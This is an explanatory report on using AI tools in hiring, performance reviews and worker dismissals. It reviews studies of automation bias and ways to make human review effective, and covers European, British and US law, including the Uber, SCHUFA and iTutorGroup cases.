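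Managers can contribute to a review only what they know about an employee's work, and AI is making some of that harder to judge. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) reports a survey of 200 directors and senior managers in Singapore, in which 63% found it harder than before to gauge an employee's original contribution. The survey's sponsor, monday.com, sells software for organising work. Most respondents had changed how they evaluate staff, and 75% of that group now gave credit for how often someone uses AI, which is easy to count but reveals little about the quality of their work.

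### What happens when the draft comes first

Suppose Leila's manager is busy and starts with the summary. The manager remembers the leave, changes the text to "despite a period of leave, Leila remained productive", and raises the rating from 2 to 3. The manager has considered only how far to move from a 2, not whether the mentoring and the repairs merited a 4, even though the edits look like careful human review.

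Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, already occurs in performance reviews without AI. Managers often see an employee's self-rating before they choose their own. Harvard Kennedy School, summarising work on this practice by Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal (2025), warns that managers may lean towards the self-rating. An AI's rating may be harder to discount than a self-rating because it may seem neutral, whereas an employee has an obvious interest in the result.

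Fluent prose may have a similar effect even without a number. "Would benefit from a stronger focus on productivity" suggests a low rating, and a manager who accepts the sentence needs to give a rating that matches it. The manager can then easily recall supporting evidence, such as the afternoon when Leila was slow to answer an email. In Wiles and Horton's study, most employers who accepted an AI-written job post changed nothing in it, and a review is more tedious to rewrite. If the first few drafts are good, the manager has even less reason to check the next one, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts.

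It therefore matters whether the manager or the AI writes first. David Walton, a partner at the law firm Fisher Phillips, advises employers to begin with something a person wrote and use AI to improve it. JPMorgan's phrase "starting point" suggests the opposite order, although the bank also bans AI scores, which limits the harm. Walton's order also fits the Hungarian results, in which feedback that a manager wrote and AI refined was received about as well as feedback the manager wrote alone.

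In Leila's case, the manager would only need to write down a provisional rating and the three or four events that justify it before opening the summary. The summary could still help, for instance by reminding the manager of a difficult case in February. Writing these notes takes some of the time that AI drafting saves. The case for doing so is also an inference from other settings, because no published experiment seems to have given managers an AI draft about their own staff and measured how much their ratings changed.

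### Why there is less evidence than for hiring

In hiring, researchers have run AI interviews with tens of thousands of real applicants and swapped names on hundreds of thousands of résumés. For performance reviews, the main field experiment had 265 participants and tested coaching. The best comparison of human and AI ratings involved strangers typing text from images. Neither study tested managers who know the employee and have to keep working with them. That relationship is the main reason to expect human review to work better here than in hiring.

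Performance reviews are hard to study, partly for practical reasons. Researchers can't invent a year of working together as easily as a convincing résumé, which takes minutes. Few employers would let a researcher assign pay rises at random, and employees' records are too private to share.

Sanctions and dismissals have the highest stakes, but there is the least evidence about them. Some firms have software for sanctioning poor work, but there seems to be no study comparing the workers it flags with those it doesn't. Most of what is known about dismissal by software comes from court cases brought by app-based drivers.

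Employers could fill some of these gaps themselves, because they can follow the people they rate. An employer could have managers and an AI rate the same staff separately, keep the AI's ratings out of every decision, and compare both sets of ratings with how the staff perform over the next year under a different manager. The comparison would be weakest for dismissed staff because the employer has no record of their later performance, as with rejected applicants.

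## Tests of ways to make human review work

Most reviewers in the hiring experiments had a few minutes with a file and a tool's advice, and nothing to help them notice when the advice was wrong. Researchers have tested several kinds of help that employers can add, but few of the tests involved professional recruiters, and many took place outside hiring.

### What a reviewer needs first

The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and others, lists four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information they need to evaluate the system's output, real power to overrule it, and intentions that suit the role. The EDPS also asks employers to give reviewers enough time and training, and to choose people with the right expertise.

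Polish job centres failed on several of these. Between 2014 and 2019 they used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes.

Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but they still often are. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, reports that in the experiment with 27 radiologists, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the supposed AI made a wrong suggestion. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

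Reviewers' intentions depend partly on their employer. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded the number of notices they issued, and many skipped the check. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed also tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of what was fair.

### Judging before seeing the advice

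Giving a verdict before seeing the tool's score should stop a reviewer from anchoring on it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the idea with simulated court cases. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the third case, the supposed AI contradicted the witnesses. Half of the participants gave their own verdict and then confirmed or changed the AI's assessment, while the other half did this in the opposite order. The table shows how many were right:

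| | Own verdict first | AI's assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdict when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Response to the AI's wrong assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Own verdict in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The first row overstates the benefit of judging first, because those participants had not yet seen the wrong advice. Once they saw it, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, and their remaining nine-point lead could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 participants gave the AI's wrong answer. Most of the others who answered incorrectly chose "medium", which lay between the witnesses' accounts and the AI's answer.

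The last row shows how much good advice can help. It doesn't show that people who judge first lose that benefit, because those participants saw the same assessment a moment later.

In Langer (2020), 122 people, mostly students, completed five rounds of a hiring task. In each round, they listened to six applicants for a sales job and chose one. Some saw an automated ranking before they listened, some saw it after making a first choice, and some never saw one. The order made no significant difference to the quality of the choices or the time they took, but people who chose first were more satisfied with their decisions. The ranking was always right and the task was easy, so the experiment could not show whether judging first helps people catch errors.

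Having reviewers make a judgement before they see the AI's answer may also lead them to hold on to wrong opinions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases outside hiring in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, after adjustment for whether the AI and the person were right. The European professionals who wrote down their criteria before seeing a tool's grades likewise stuck to those criteria and did not make better choices.

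The reviewer's first verdict therefore has to be good. In *Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions* (2017), participants chose somewhat better applicants when they had an analysis of the job and a tool for rating each applicant against it, especially if they also had a reason to make an effort. An employer could give reviewers a short form listing the job's requirements and save their answers before revealing the score. If the verdict and the score disagree, a second person could decide, so that the first reviewer doesn't just switch to "maybe".

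### Explanations of the advice

An explanation should let a reviewer see where the tool went wrong. *Explainable person–job recommendations* (2025), a review of 85 studies, advises employers to choose screening tools that show which skill matched which requirement, because clear explanations make recruiters work faster and trust the tool more. But a recruiter who trusts a wrong score and acts on it quickly is less likely to catch the mistake.

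Tests in other fields suggest that this danger is real. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of an online panel made decisions about tutoring. Wrong AI suggestions led both groups to make more errors, whether the AI gave only a label, wrote out its reasoning or highlighted parts of the text. When the AI was wrong and gave only a label, the tutors erred 66% of the time and the panel 76%. When it wrote out its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly, so the reasoning may have reduced the benefit of the tutors' expertise.

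Other studies found that explanations help, for example when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have money at stake. The pooled analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on the performance of people working with AI.

An explanation is probably most useful when the reviewer can check it. A recruiter can check "no driving licence found" against the résumé, where the licence may be listed under another name, but has nothing to look up for "strong leadership profile". Zhao and Wei propose an experiment comparing people working alone, people given only a prediction, and people given a prediction linked to evidence in the file. No one seems to have run such a test with recruiters yet.

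### Warnings and training on errors

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) is the most relevant test of warnings, although 90% of its 93 participants were full-time students. The participants used a dashboard to pick five of ten applicants for each of two management jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister".

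Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that such systems can make errors and that it was essential to check. Another read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

| | Basic description | Warning about errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
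| Correct picks out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct picks out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning nearly doubled the number of detail pages people opened for the first job. It did not reliably improve their choices, but it made them think they had chosen better, so an employer could not have found out whether the warning worked by asking them.

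The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since every group averaged more than four correct picks out of five. Participants who opened more detail pages tended to choose better, but that may be because they were more careful people.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with a simulated medical task. Participants classified pictures of cells by their main colour. The AI's advice was wrong on ten of the 60 pictures, all of the same type. In the first experiment, students who had read that 20% of the advice was wrong made errors on 13% of those ten pictures, compared with 29% for students who had read nothing about accuracy. Students who had read that 80% of the advice was correct made errors on 20%, but the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance.

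In the second experiment, a general warning cut the error rate from about 30% to 17%. In the third, the same warning reduced errors somewhat, but people who received the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without it.

The AI also continued to influence people after the researchers switched it off. In the second experiment, people who had not read a warning misclassified about 28% of the same type of picture after the switch-off, while people who had read one misclassified about 14%. A recruiter who has used a biased tool for months may therefore no longer be neutral when judging files it has not scored.

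People learned from these warnings that errors existed, but not where to find them. Training could be more specific. In Kupfer's experiment, for example, it could have included three applicants with a "Magister" whom the dashboard had marked down. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers a sample of the system's failures. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies of industrial process control in which people who had experienced failures in training relied less on the system afterwards, though this is an improvement only if they reject the bad advice and still follow the good advice.

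HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* also lists the implicit association test as a possible solution, but the evidence for it is weak.

### Making reviewers give reasons

Kupfer's participants felt more responsible when they had read about their legal duty (3.50 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they did not check significantly more or choose better. Expecting to defend a decision should make people check it more carefully, but the pressure in this study was mild because most participants were students with no job at risk, and the researchers never actually asked for their reasons.

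Kupfer and colleagues cite more encouraging results from earlier flight simulations, in which making people responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. They also cite work suggesting that people perform better when they are held accountable for how they decided rather than for the result. A manager should therefore ask a recruiter "Which part of the file supports this?" rather than blame them when a hire turns out badly.

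Being watched can also make people reject good advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers who knew that an HR evaluator could see how much they relied on AI recommendations followed them less than other workers did. To produce the same drop in the other group, the researchers had to reverse a random 14% of the recommendations that group had accepted.

When an employer requires written reasons only for overrides, reviewers are under pressure to agree with the tool because agreeing is less work. It would be fairer to ask for reasons in a random selection of cases, including some in which the reviewer agreed.

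### Inserting files with known answers

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that organisations secretly insert mistakes into AI advice to see who notices. The organisation would then correct any harm and explain the exercise to staff. The researchers compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees. Airport security uses a similar test. Screeners regularly see fictional weapons that software inserts into their X-ray images at unpredictable times, and the software immediately shows whether they caught or missed each one.

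A recruiter's queue could include an invented applicant who meets every requirement but has a low score, and another who has a high score but lacks a compulsory licence. Someone would have to remove both before they took an interview place. Inventing applicants is safer than changing the scores of real applicants, who could lose a job because of the test.

The queue also needs invented applicants with correct scores. Otherwise, a recruiter who overruled the tool every time would score perfectly. The employer should be careful about judging individual recruiters, because one who catches eight of ten inserted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

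Hunter and colleagues argue for these drills but did not test them. They acknowledge that staff may become anxious, start rejecting good advice or switch to AI tools that the employer doesn't monitor. Drills also work only where the right answer is clear, so they can measure whether a recruiter notices a missing licence but not whether the recruiter recognises a promising manager. Still, drills give reviewers a reason to stay alert while letting the employer keep a more accurate tool. Dell'Acqua's model might instead support buying a less accurate one.

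### A second look at rejected applicants

Unsuitable people who pass a screening step still face an interview, but nobody looks again at suitable people rejected at screening. A second reviewer could reread the rejected applications. The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes principle", in which the second person either checks the first person's decision or judges the case without knowing that decision.

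Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the suitable applicants whom the tool has rejected. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If the second reviewer always follows the first, both will miss 30%. Two people who see the same low score will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the second reviewer should see neither the score nor the first reviewer's decision.

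There seems to be no experiment on second reviews of applicants rejected by AI. The nearest evidence Kupfer and colleagues cite is a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Crew members work together and see the same instruments, so this result is weak evidence about two recruiters who read a file separately.

### Reading 1,000 applications, or 300

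These remedies all take time. Reading 1,000 applications properly, at four minutes each, takes about 67 hours. In the smaller micro1 experiment reported in *Better Together* (2025), no recruiter had more than 266 candidates, few enough to evaluate each in detail. In the larger one, with thousands of applicants, recruiters had to take shortcuts.

In an invented case, the tool's scores divide the 1,000 applicants into 100 clear passes, 200 borderline cases and 700 clear rejections. The employer could have someone read only the borderline files and a random sample of 100 rejections, which would take 20 hours. Suppose 35 of the 700 rejected applicants are suitable, and the reviewer recognises 80% of the suitable applicants whose files they read.

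| | Read everything | Borderline cases and sample |
|---|---|---|
| Applications read | 1,000 | 300 |
| Time | 67 hours | 20 hours |
| Suitable rejected applicants whose files someone reads | 35 | about 5 |
| Recovered by the reviewer | 28 | about 4 |
| Still rejected | 7 | about 31 |

A reviewer who reads every application will miss seven suitable applicants, and probably more if the reviewer is tired or can see the low scores. Reading every application also introduces new errors. If the reviewer wrongly passes one in 20 of the 665 unsuitable applicants, 33 of them will advance alongside the 28 suitable ones.

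Reviewing only borderline applicants misses most of the tool's confident mistakes. An applicant whose degree the tool doesn't recognise may score 12 out of 100, far below the borderline, and nobody would read their file. Nobody reads the files of the 100 clear passes either, so interviewers have to spot anyone unsuitable among them.

The sample's main purpose is to measure how often the tool wrongly rejects people. Finding four mistakes in 100 files suggests about 24 more in the other 600. The employer can then read those 600 files too, which takes another 40 hours. The EDPS objects that sampling usually finds errors only after they have done harm, but an employer can avoid this by holding all rejections until someone has read the sample.

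Finding no mistakes in the sample doesn't rule out mistakes among the rest of the 700. If 19 of the 700 were suitable, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 5% of the time, so even a reviewer who never misses a mistake could find none. Mistakes that affect a small group are easier to miss. If the tool wrongly rejects 14 people with a particular foreign degree, the sample will include two of them on average and none about 11% of the time. The EDPS therefore recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain. Hiding the scores and mixing the sampled files with the borderline ones would also help, because the reviewer couldn't tell which files the tool rejected.

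Sampling is a check on the tool, but however well the employer draws the sample, the tool alone has decided about the 600 people whose files nobody reads.

### Monitoring overrides and outcomes

Employers can also look for problems in their records of past decisions. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Agudo and colleagues cite a 96.8% rate of agreement between officials and RisCanvi, a tool Catalan prisons use to predict reoffending. Yet only 18% of the inmates RisCanvi rated as high risk went on to reoffend. Agreeing this often with a tool that is often wrong about high-risk inmates is a warning sign.

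For most hiring tools, nobody knows the error rate, so the rate of agreement means little. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains what else the record needs. If a reviewer's first judgement was the same as the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the reviewer relied on it. If the two differed, there are four informative outcomes:

| First judgement | AI's advice | Reviewer keeps first judgement | Reviewer switches |
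|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

To fill in this table, an employer needs reviewers to record a verdict before they see the advice, and someone must know the right answer. The right answer is known for inserted files and for requirements that someone can verify, such as a licence. In other cases, the employer can still see how often reviewers change their verdicts after seeing the advice, and in which direction.

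The record should also show who benefits from overrides. Suppose that over a year a tool recommends rejecting 200 men and 200 women, and recruiters reverse 30 of the men's rejections and 16 of the women's. The override rate is 15% for men and 8% for women. The overall rate of 11.5% suggests that the recruiters are paying attention, but it doesn't show this difference. More of the men may have deserved a reversal, so the next step is to have someone reread the files without names or scores.

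Measuring results at each stage, as Kaya and Bogers did at Jobindex, helps locate such a gap. An employer that measures only the final result can't tell whether the tool or its staff caused an imbalance, or whether one is hiding the other's bias.

Zhao and Wei suggest recording how long reviewers take, how often they correct the AI and how serious the remaining errors are. Employers should not turn any of these into a target. If managers expected recruiters to override 10% of recommendations, recruiters could comply by reversing good advice.

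## European law and the drivers dismissed by software

An employer in Europe may have to prove in court that its human review was real. Uber tried to do so in 2023 and mostly failed. The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A decision is solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in it. Uber had staff who were supposed to check its software, so the judges had to decide whether their work counted as meaningful involvement.

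### Two employees in Kraków

Uber's fraud software applied dozens of rules to data about its drivers. For example, it could flag "cancellation fraud" if a driver repeatedly cancelled rides within a short time. These alerts went to Uber's operational risk team. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, internal protocols required the team to consider other facts before confirming or ruling out fraud. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account.

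Uber messaged four drivers to say that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages did not explain what the driver had done. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, with support from Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for workers' rights over their data. They lost at first. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the lower court accepted the two-person check as "meaningful human intervention".

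On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four. Uber had described its procedure but had not shown how the staff influenced these decisions. It also had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, according to the judgment as quoted in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023). The team worked in Kraków, and the court saw no evidence that anyone there had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures showing that staff talked to suspended drivers before making a final decision.

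Two more details counted against Uber, according to Biber (2024) in *Between Humans and Machines*. Uber's own privacy statement described the deactivation of fraudulent users as an automated decision, and its messages to drivers were too general to name any conduct. The court concluded that the staff's involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The fourth driver lost. Uber had held a personal interview with this driver before closing the account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

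Uber lost mainly because it could not prove that the staff in Kraków had properly reviewed the three cases, though nobody showed that they hadn't. A company with the same two-person rule and good case notes might have won. The interview is also a fairly easy test to pass, since an interviewer can listen and then do what the software suggested. Still, it lets a driver mention something that isn't in the data, such as passengers who asked for the cancellations.

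In two other judgments on the same day, the court ruled on requests for information from six Uber drivers and three drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. The Ola case was about access to data, including a "fraud probability score", not dismissal. The court also treated these scores, and the software that set fares and allocated rides, as solely automated decision-making. It ordered the companies to disclose the main factors and their relative weight, and rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Uber did not fully comply in the dismissal case, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a penalty of €584,000 that October.

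### A fine for having no reviewer

The Dutch data protection authority later found that some decisions at Uber did not have even a symbolic reviewer. In August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000 for incidents between 2018 and 2022, after a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaint, lists the decisions made with a "complete absence of human intervention". Software had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had temporarily or permanently blocked others for low customer ratings.

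Uber has appealed. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says the fraud suspensions were usually brief, it had never automated a permanent deactivation, and only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. The figure of 126 covers one year and excludes temporary suspensions by the software, so it is a poor measure of how many people lost income. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover. Uber has stopped the practices, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

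WIE International, a foundation suing Uber in the Netherlands, argues that automated pay and ride allocation also break Article 22. This claim could matter more for everyday management because, if it succeeds, the restriction will apply to decisions that software makes many times a day.

### What Article 22 allows

The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting "without any human intervention" as one of two examples of a decision with serious effects. Losing an Uber account clearly had such effects. The court noted that the drivers lost their income through the app and could not recover what they had invested in the work, and that the accusation of fraud might endanger their taxi licences.

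Under Article 22's three exceptions, an employer may use a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the employer relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards, and stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

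Consent rarely helps an employer, because an applicant who fears rejection is not really free to refuse. The contract exception is wider than it looks. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically sift them without automation. The junior developer job at micro1, with 34,493 applicants, might fit that description. A job with 350 applicants probably wouldn't, since spending four minutes on each application would take about 23 hours.

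To contest a decision, people also need to know why it went against them. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Uber and Ola judgments, Metikoš (2023) welcomes the explanations that the court ordered but criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Under that reading, an employer that adds a meaningful human reviewer removes the worker's right to learn how the algorithm worked, even if the algorithm had the most influence on the result. Austria's regulator took a broader view of the right in 2020, and Metikoš hopes that view will prevail.

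### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has made it much harder for employers to argue that Article 22 doesn't concern them because their tool only recommends, as many would. It did so in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had given her a poor score. Because it was the bank that refused the loan, it was unclear whether SCHUFA had decided anything.

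The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself a solely automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the automated decisions*, the key fact was that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had warned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection, because they would struggle to use their rights to get information about the score and to have wrong data corrected or erased.

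The judges did not discuss employment, but Aza (2024), in *Scores as Decisions?*, considers the ruling significant for algorithmic decisions at work. Hamburg's data protection regulator also saw implications for AI in general. On the day of the judgment, it warned in *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (Datenschutz Hamburg, 2023) that automated decisions "must not play a decisive role".

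When a recruiter opens only the top 90 of 350 ranked files, nobody looks at the other 260, so Article 22 probably applies to their rejection even without the SCHUFA ruling.

The ruling matters more if the recruiter glances at all 350 files and rejects 255 of the bottom 260. That is 98%, which looks very close to the bank's "almost all cases". But the percentage alone can't settle whether Article 22 applies. Bristows points out that a score may fall outside it where the person deciding relies heavily on other factors. If the recruiter read each file and found that the 255 lacked a licence the job requires, the rejections would match the tool's scores without relying on them. To show this, the employer would need the kind of evidence Uber lacked, a record of what the recruiter looked at and why each applicant failed.

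The ranking got the top 90 applicants' files read, but it did not get them interviews. If the recruiter then judges them on their files, the score has probably not decided their cases. The CJEU set no percentage at which a recommendation becomes a decision, so employers whose practices fall between these examples can't be sure whether their scores count as decisions. An employer normally remains responsible even when a software vendor scores applicants on its behalf.

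### Which tools the AI Act treats as high-risk

Article 22 offers little protection when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also covers tools that only advise. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that targets job adverts, filters applications or evaluates candidates. It also includes software used in decisions on existing staff's working terms, promotion or dismissal, in monitoring or evaluating their performance, and in allocating tasks based on their behaviour or traits. Lawmakers explained in the preamble that they listed these uses because such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods, repeat old patterns of discrimination and intrude on privacy.

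A tool used in one of these areas can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't materially influence decisions. Under the Act, it may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves something a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. The exemption doesn't cover tools that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance, reliability or behaviour.

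The table applies these rules to common tasks. It is a reading of the Act's text, and courts may draw the lines differently.

| Task | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a job advert | Not high-risk | The list covers targeting adverts, not writing them |
| Scheduling interviews | Not high-risk | Narrow procedural task |
| Sorting CV text into fields | Not high-risk if it evaluates nobody | Procedural or preparatory task |
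| Correcting the style of a manager's finished review | Not high-risk | Improves completed human work |
| Ranking applicants | High-risk | Profiles them |
| Proposing a rating from activity data | High-risk | Profiles the employee |

The order of work can therefore change a tool's legal status. If a manager writes the review and AI improves the wording, the tool is probably exempt. If AI drafts an assessment from the employee's records and the manager edits it, the AI has no finished human work to improve. Anchoring is a practical reason to prefer that the manager write first.

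Makers decide whether their own tools are exempt, though they must document their reasoning. A company that sells a ranking tool has an interest in calling it preparation, so regulators will have to check such claims.

### What makers and employers must do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

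Under Article 26, an employer that uses a high-risk system must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor how the system performs, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Before using the system at work, the employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

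The Act also narrows the gap that Metikoš identified. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if the decision wasn't solely automated.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk employment tools were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. In the meantime, the GDPR applies, as does the Act's ban on software that infers people's emotions at work, which has exceptions for medical and safety purposes.

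Biber, writing about the draft Act, finds it promising that lawmakers recognised automation bias, but thinks they gave too little attention to two other sources of error. The system itself may be biased, and it may reject an applicant for a trivial mistake that a colleague would forgive, such as misspelling a name on a form.

Awareness is also a modest requirement. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals warned about a tool's bias followed its recommendations about as often as others followed those of a fair tool. Article 26 doesn't mention time, which recruiters with hundreds of files lack most, although "support" could include it. Neither article sets a minimum for how many of the tool's errors reviewers must catch. An employer might therefore satisfy much of the wording with a trained reviewer who has full authority but catches almost no errors.

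### When only a person may dismiss

The EU has gone further for work organised through apps. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, even if the worker consents to an automated decision. The practice of automatically blocking drivers suspected of fraud would therefore break the rule, even if the block were brief.

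The platform must give written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. These protections also cover self-employed workers, which matters because platforms often dispute that their drivers are employees.

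The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, train them, and give them the authority to override automated decisions. Platforms must not dismiss or punish these reviewers for doing so. This protection addresses the fear of blame that stops some reviewers from overruling a system. But the rules do not cover a bank clerk or a warehouse worker whose employer uses similar software, unless the work is organised through a digital labour platform.

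How much a driver gains depends on the country. The directive binds governments, which had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Where a government has missed the deadline, a driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. National rules already differed widely. Spain has required companies since 2021 to tell staff representatives how algorithms affect working conditions, but this doesn't guarantee that a person decides.

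### The British test

The drivers who sued in Amsterdam worked mainly in Britain, where the law has since changed. Worker Info Exchange warned in 2023 that a bill before Parliament would remove the protection workers had just won. That bill never passed, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a similar change, which took effect in February 2026.

British employers may now make solely automated decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, unless the decision uses sensitive data. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, so a recruiter's approval may not count as meaningful involvement if they confirm a ranking without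 reading the files.

In the example of the 350 applicants, a British employer could let the tool reject the 260 if the data isn't sensitive and discrimination law allows it. But the employer would have to tell the rejected applicants about the decision and offer a person who can reconsider it. An employer that wrongly believes its recruiter is meaningfully involved will do neither. The ICO found that many employers are probably in this position, which suggests that many British applicants are not getting the safeguards that replaced the old restriction.

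### Should the law rely on reviewers at all?

All these rules assume that a person can improve on the software or at least catch its worst mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people are mostly unable to do this. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame from the organisation that chose it to an employee who had little chance of correcting it. Green proposes that institutions should first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

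The experiments with reviewers largely support this objection. Two employees in Kraków who agree with a fraud signal may add no judgement of their own.

One reply is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. Biber describes an Italian case in which software used by the education ministry had sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. In 2019 an administrative court in Lazio took the strongest form of this view, holding that such software may only assist officials and that even a perfect program could never fully replace a person's inquiry and judgement. The case concerned public administration, so its principle doesn't automatically bind private employers. The reasoning is still relevant to dismissal, because someone who loses their livelihood can reasonably expect another person to hear them and answer for the decision.

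This reply justifies some kinds of review better than others. A person who hears a driver's explanation can learn something the software didn't know, and the driver can hold that person's employer to the reasons given. A recruiter who approves a list of rejections doesn't hear from the candidates and often gives no reasons. Green's demand for evidence still makes sense where review serves accountability, because an appeal that never changes a decision offers the worker little beyond a chance to complain.

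The right to contest is also of little use to rejected applicants who don't know that a tool was involved, and the AI Act won't require employers to tell them until December 2027.

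## United States law and the Workday case

No general federal law in the United States requires a person to review what hiring software proposes. Discrimination law applies the same way whether a recruiter or a program rejects an applicant. The applicant can sue over intentional discrimination or over disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without a good enough business reason. In a disparate impact case, an employer can't escape liability just by showing that someone approved the tool's rejections. Who made the decision still affects whom the applicant can sue.

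### A fixed age rule at iTutorGroup

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, the company programmed its application software in 2020 to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. More than 200 qualified applicants lost their chance this way. One of them applied twice with the same details but a later date of birth the second time, and got an interview only as the younger person. The EEOC sued in 2022, and in August 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

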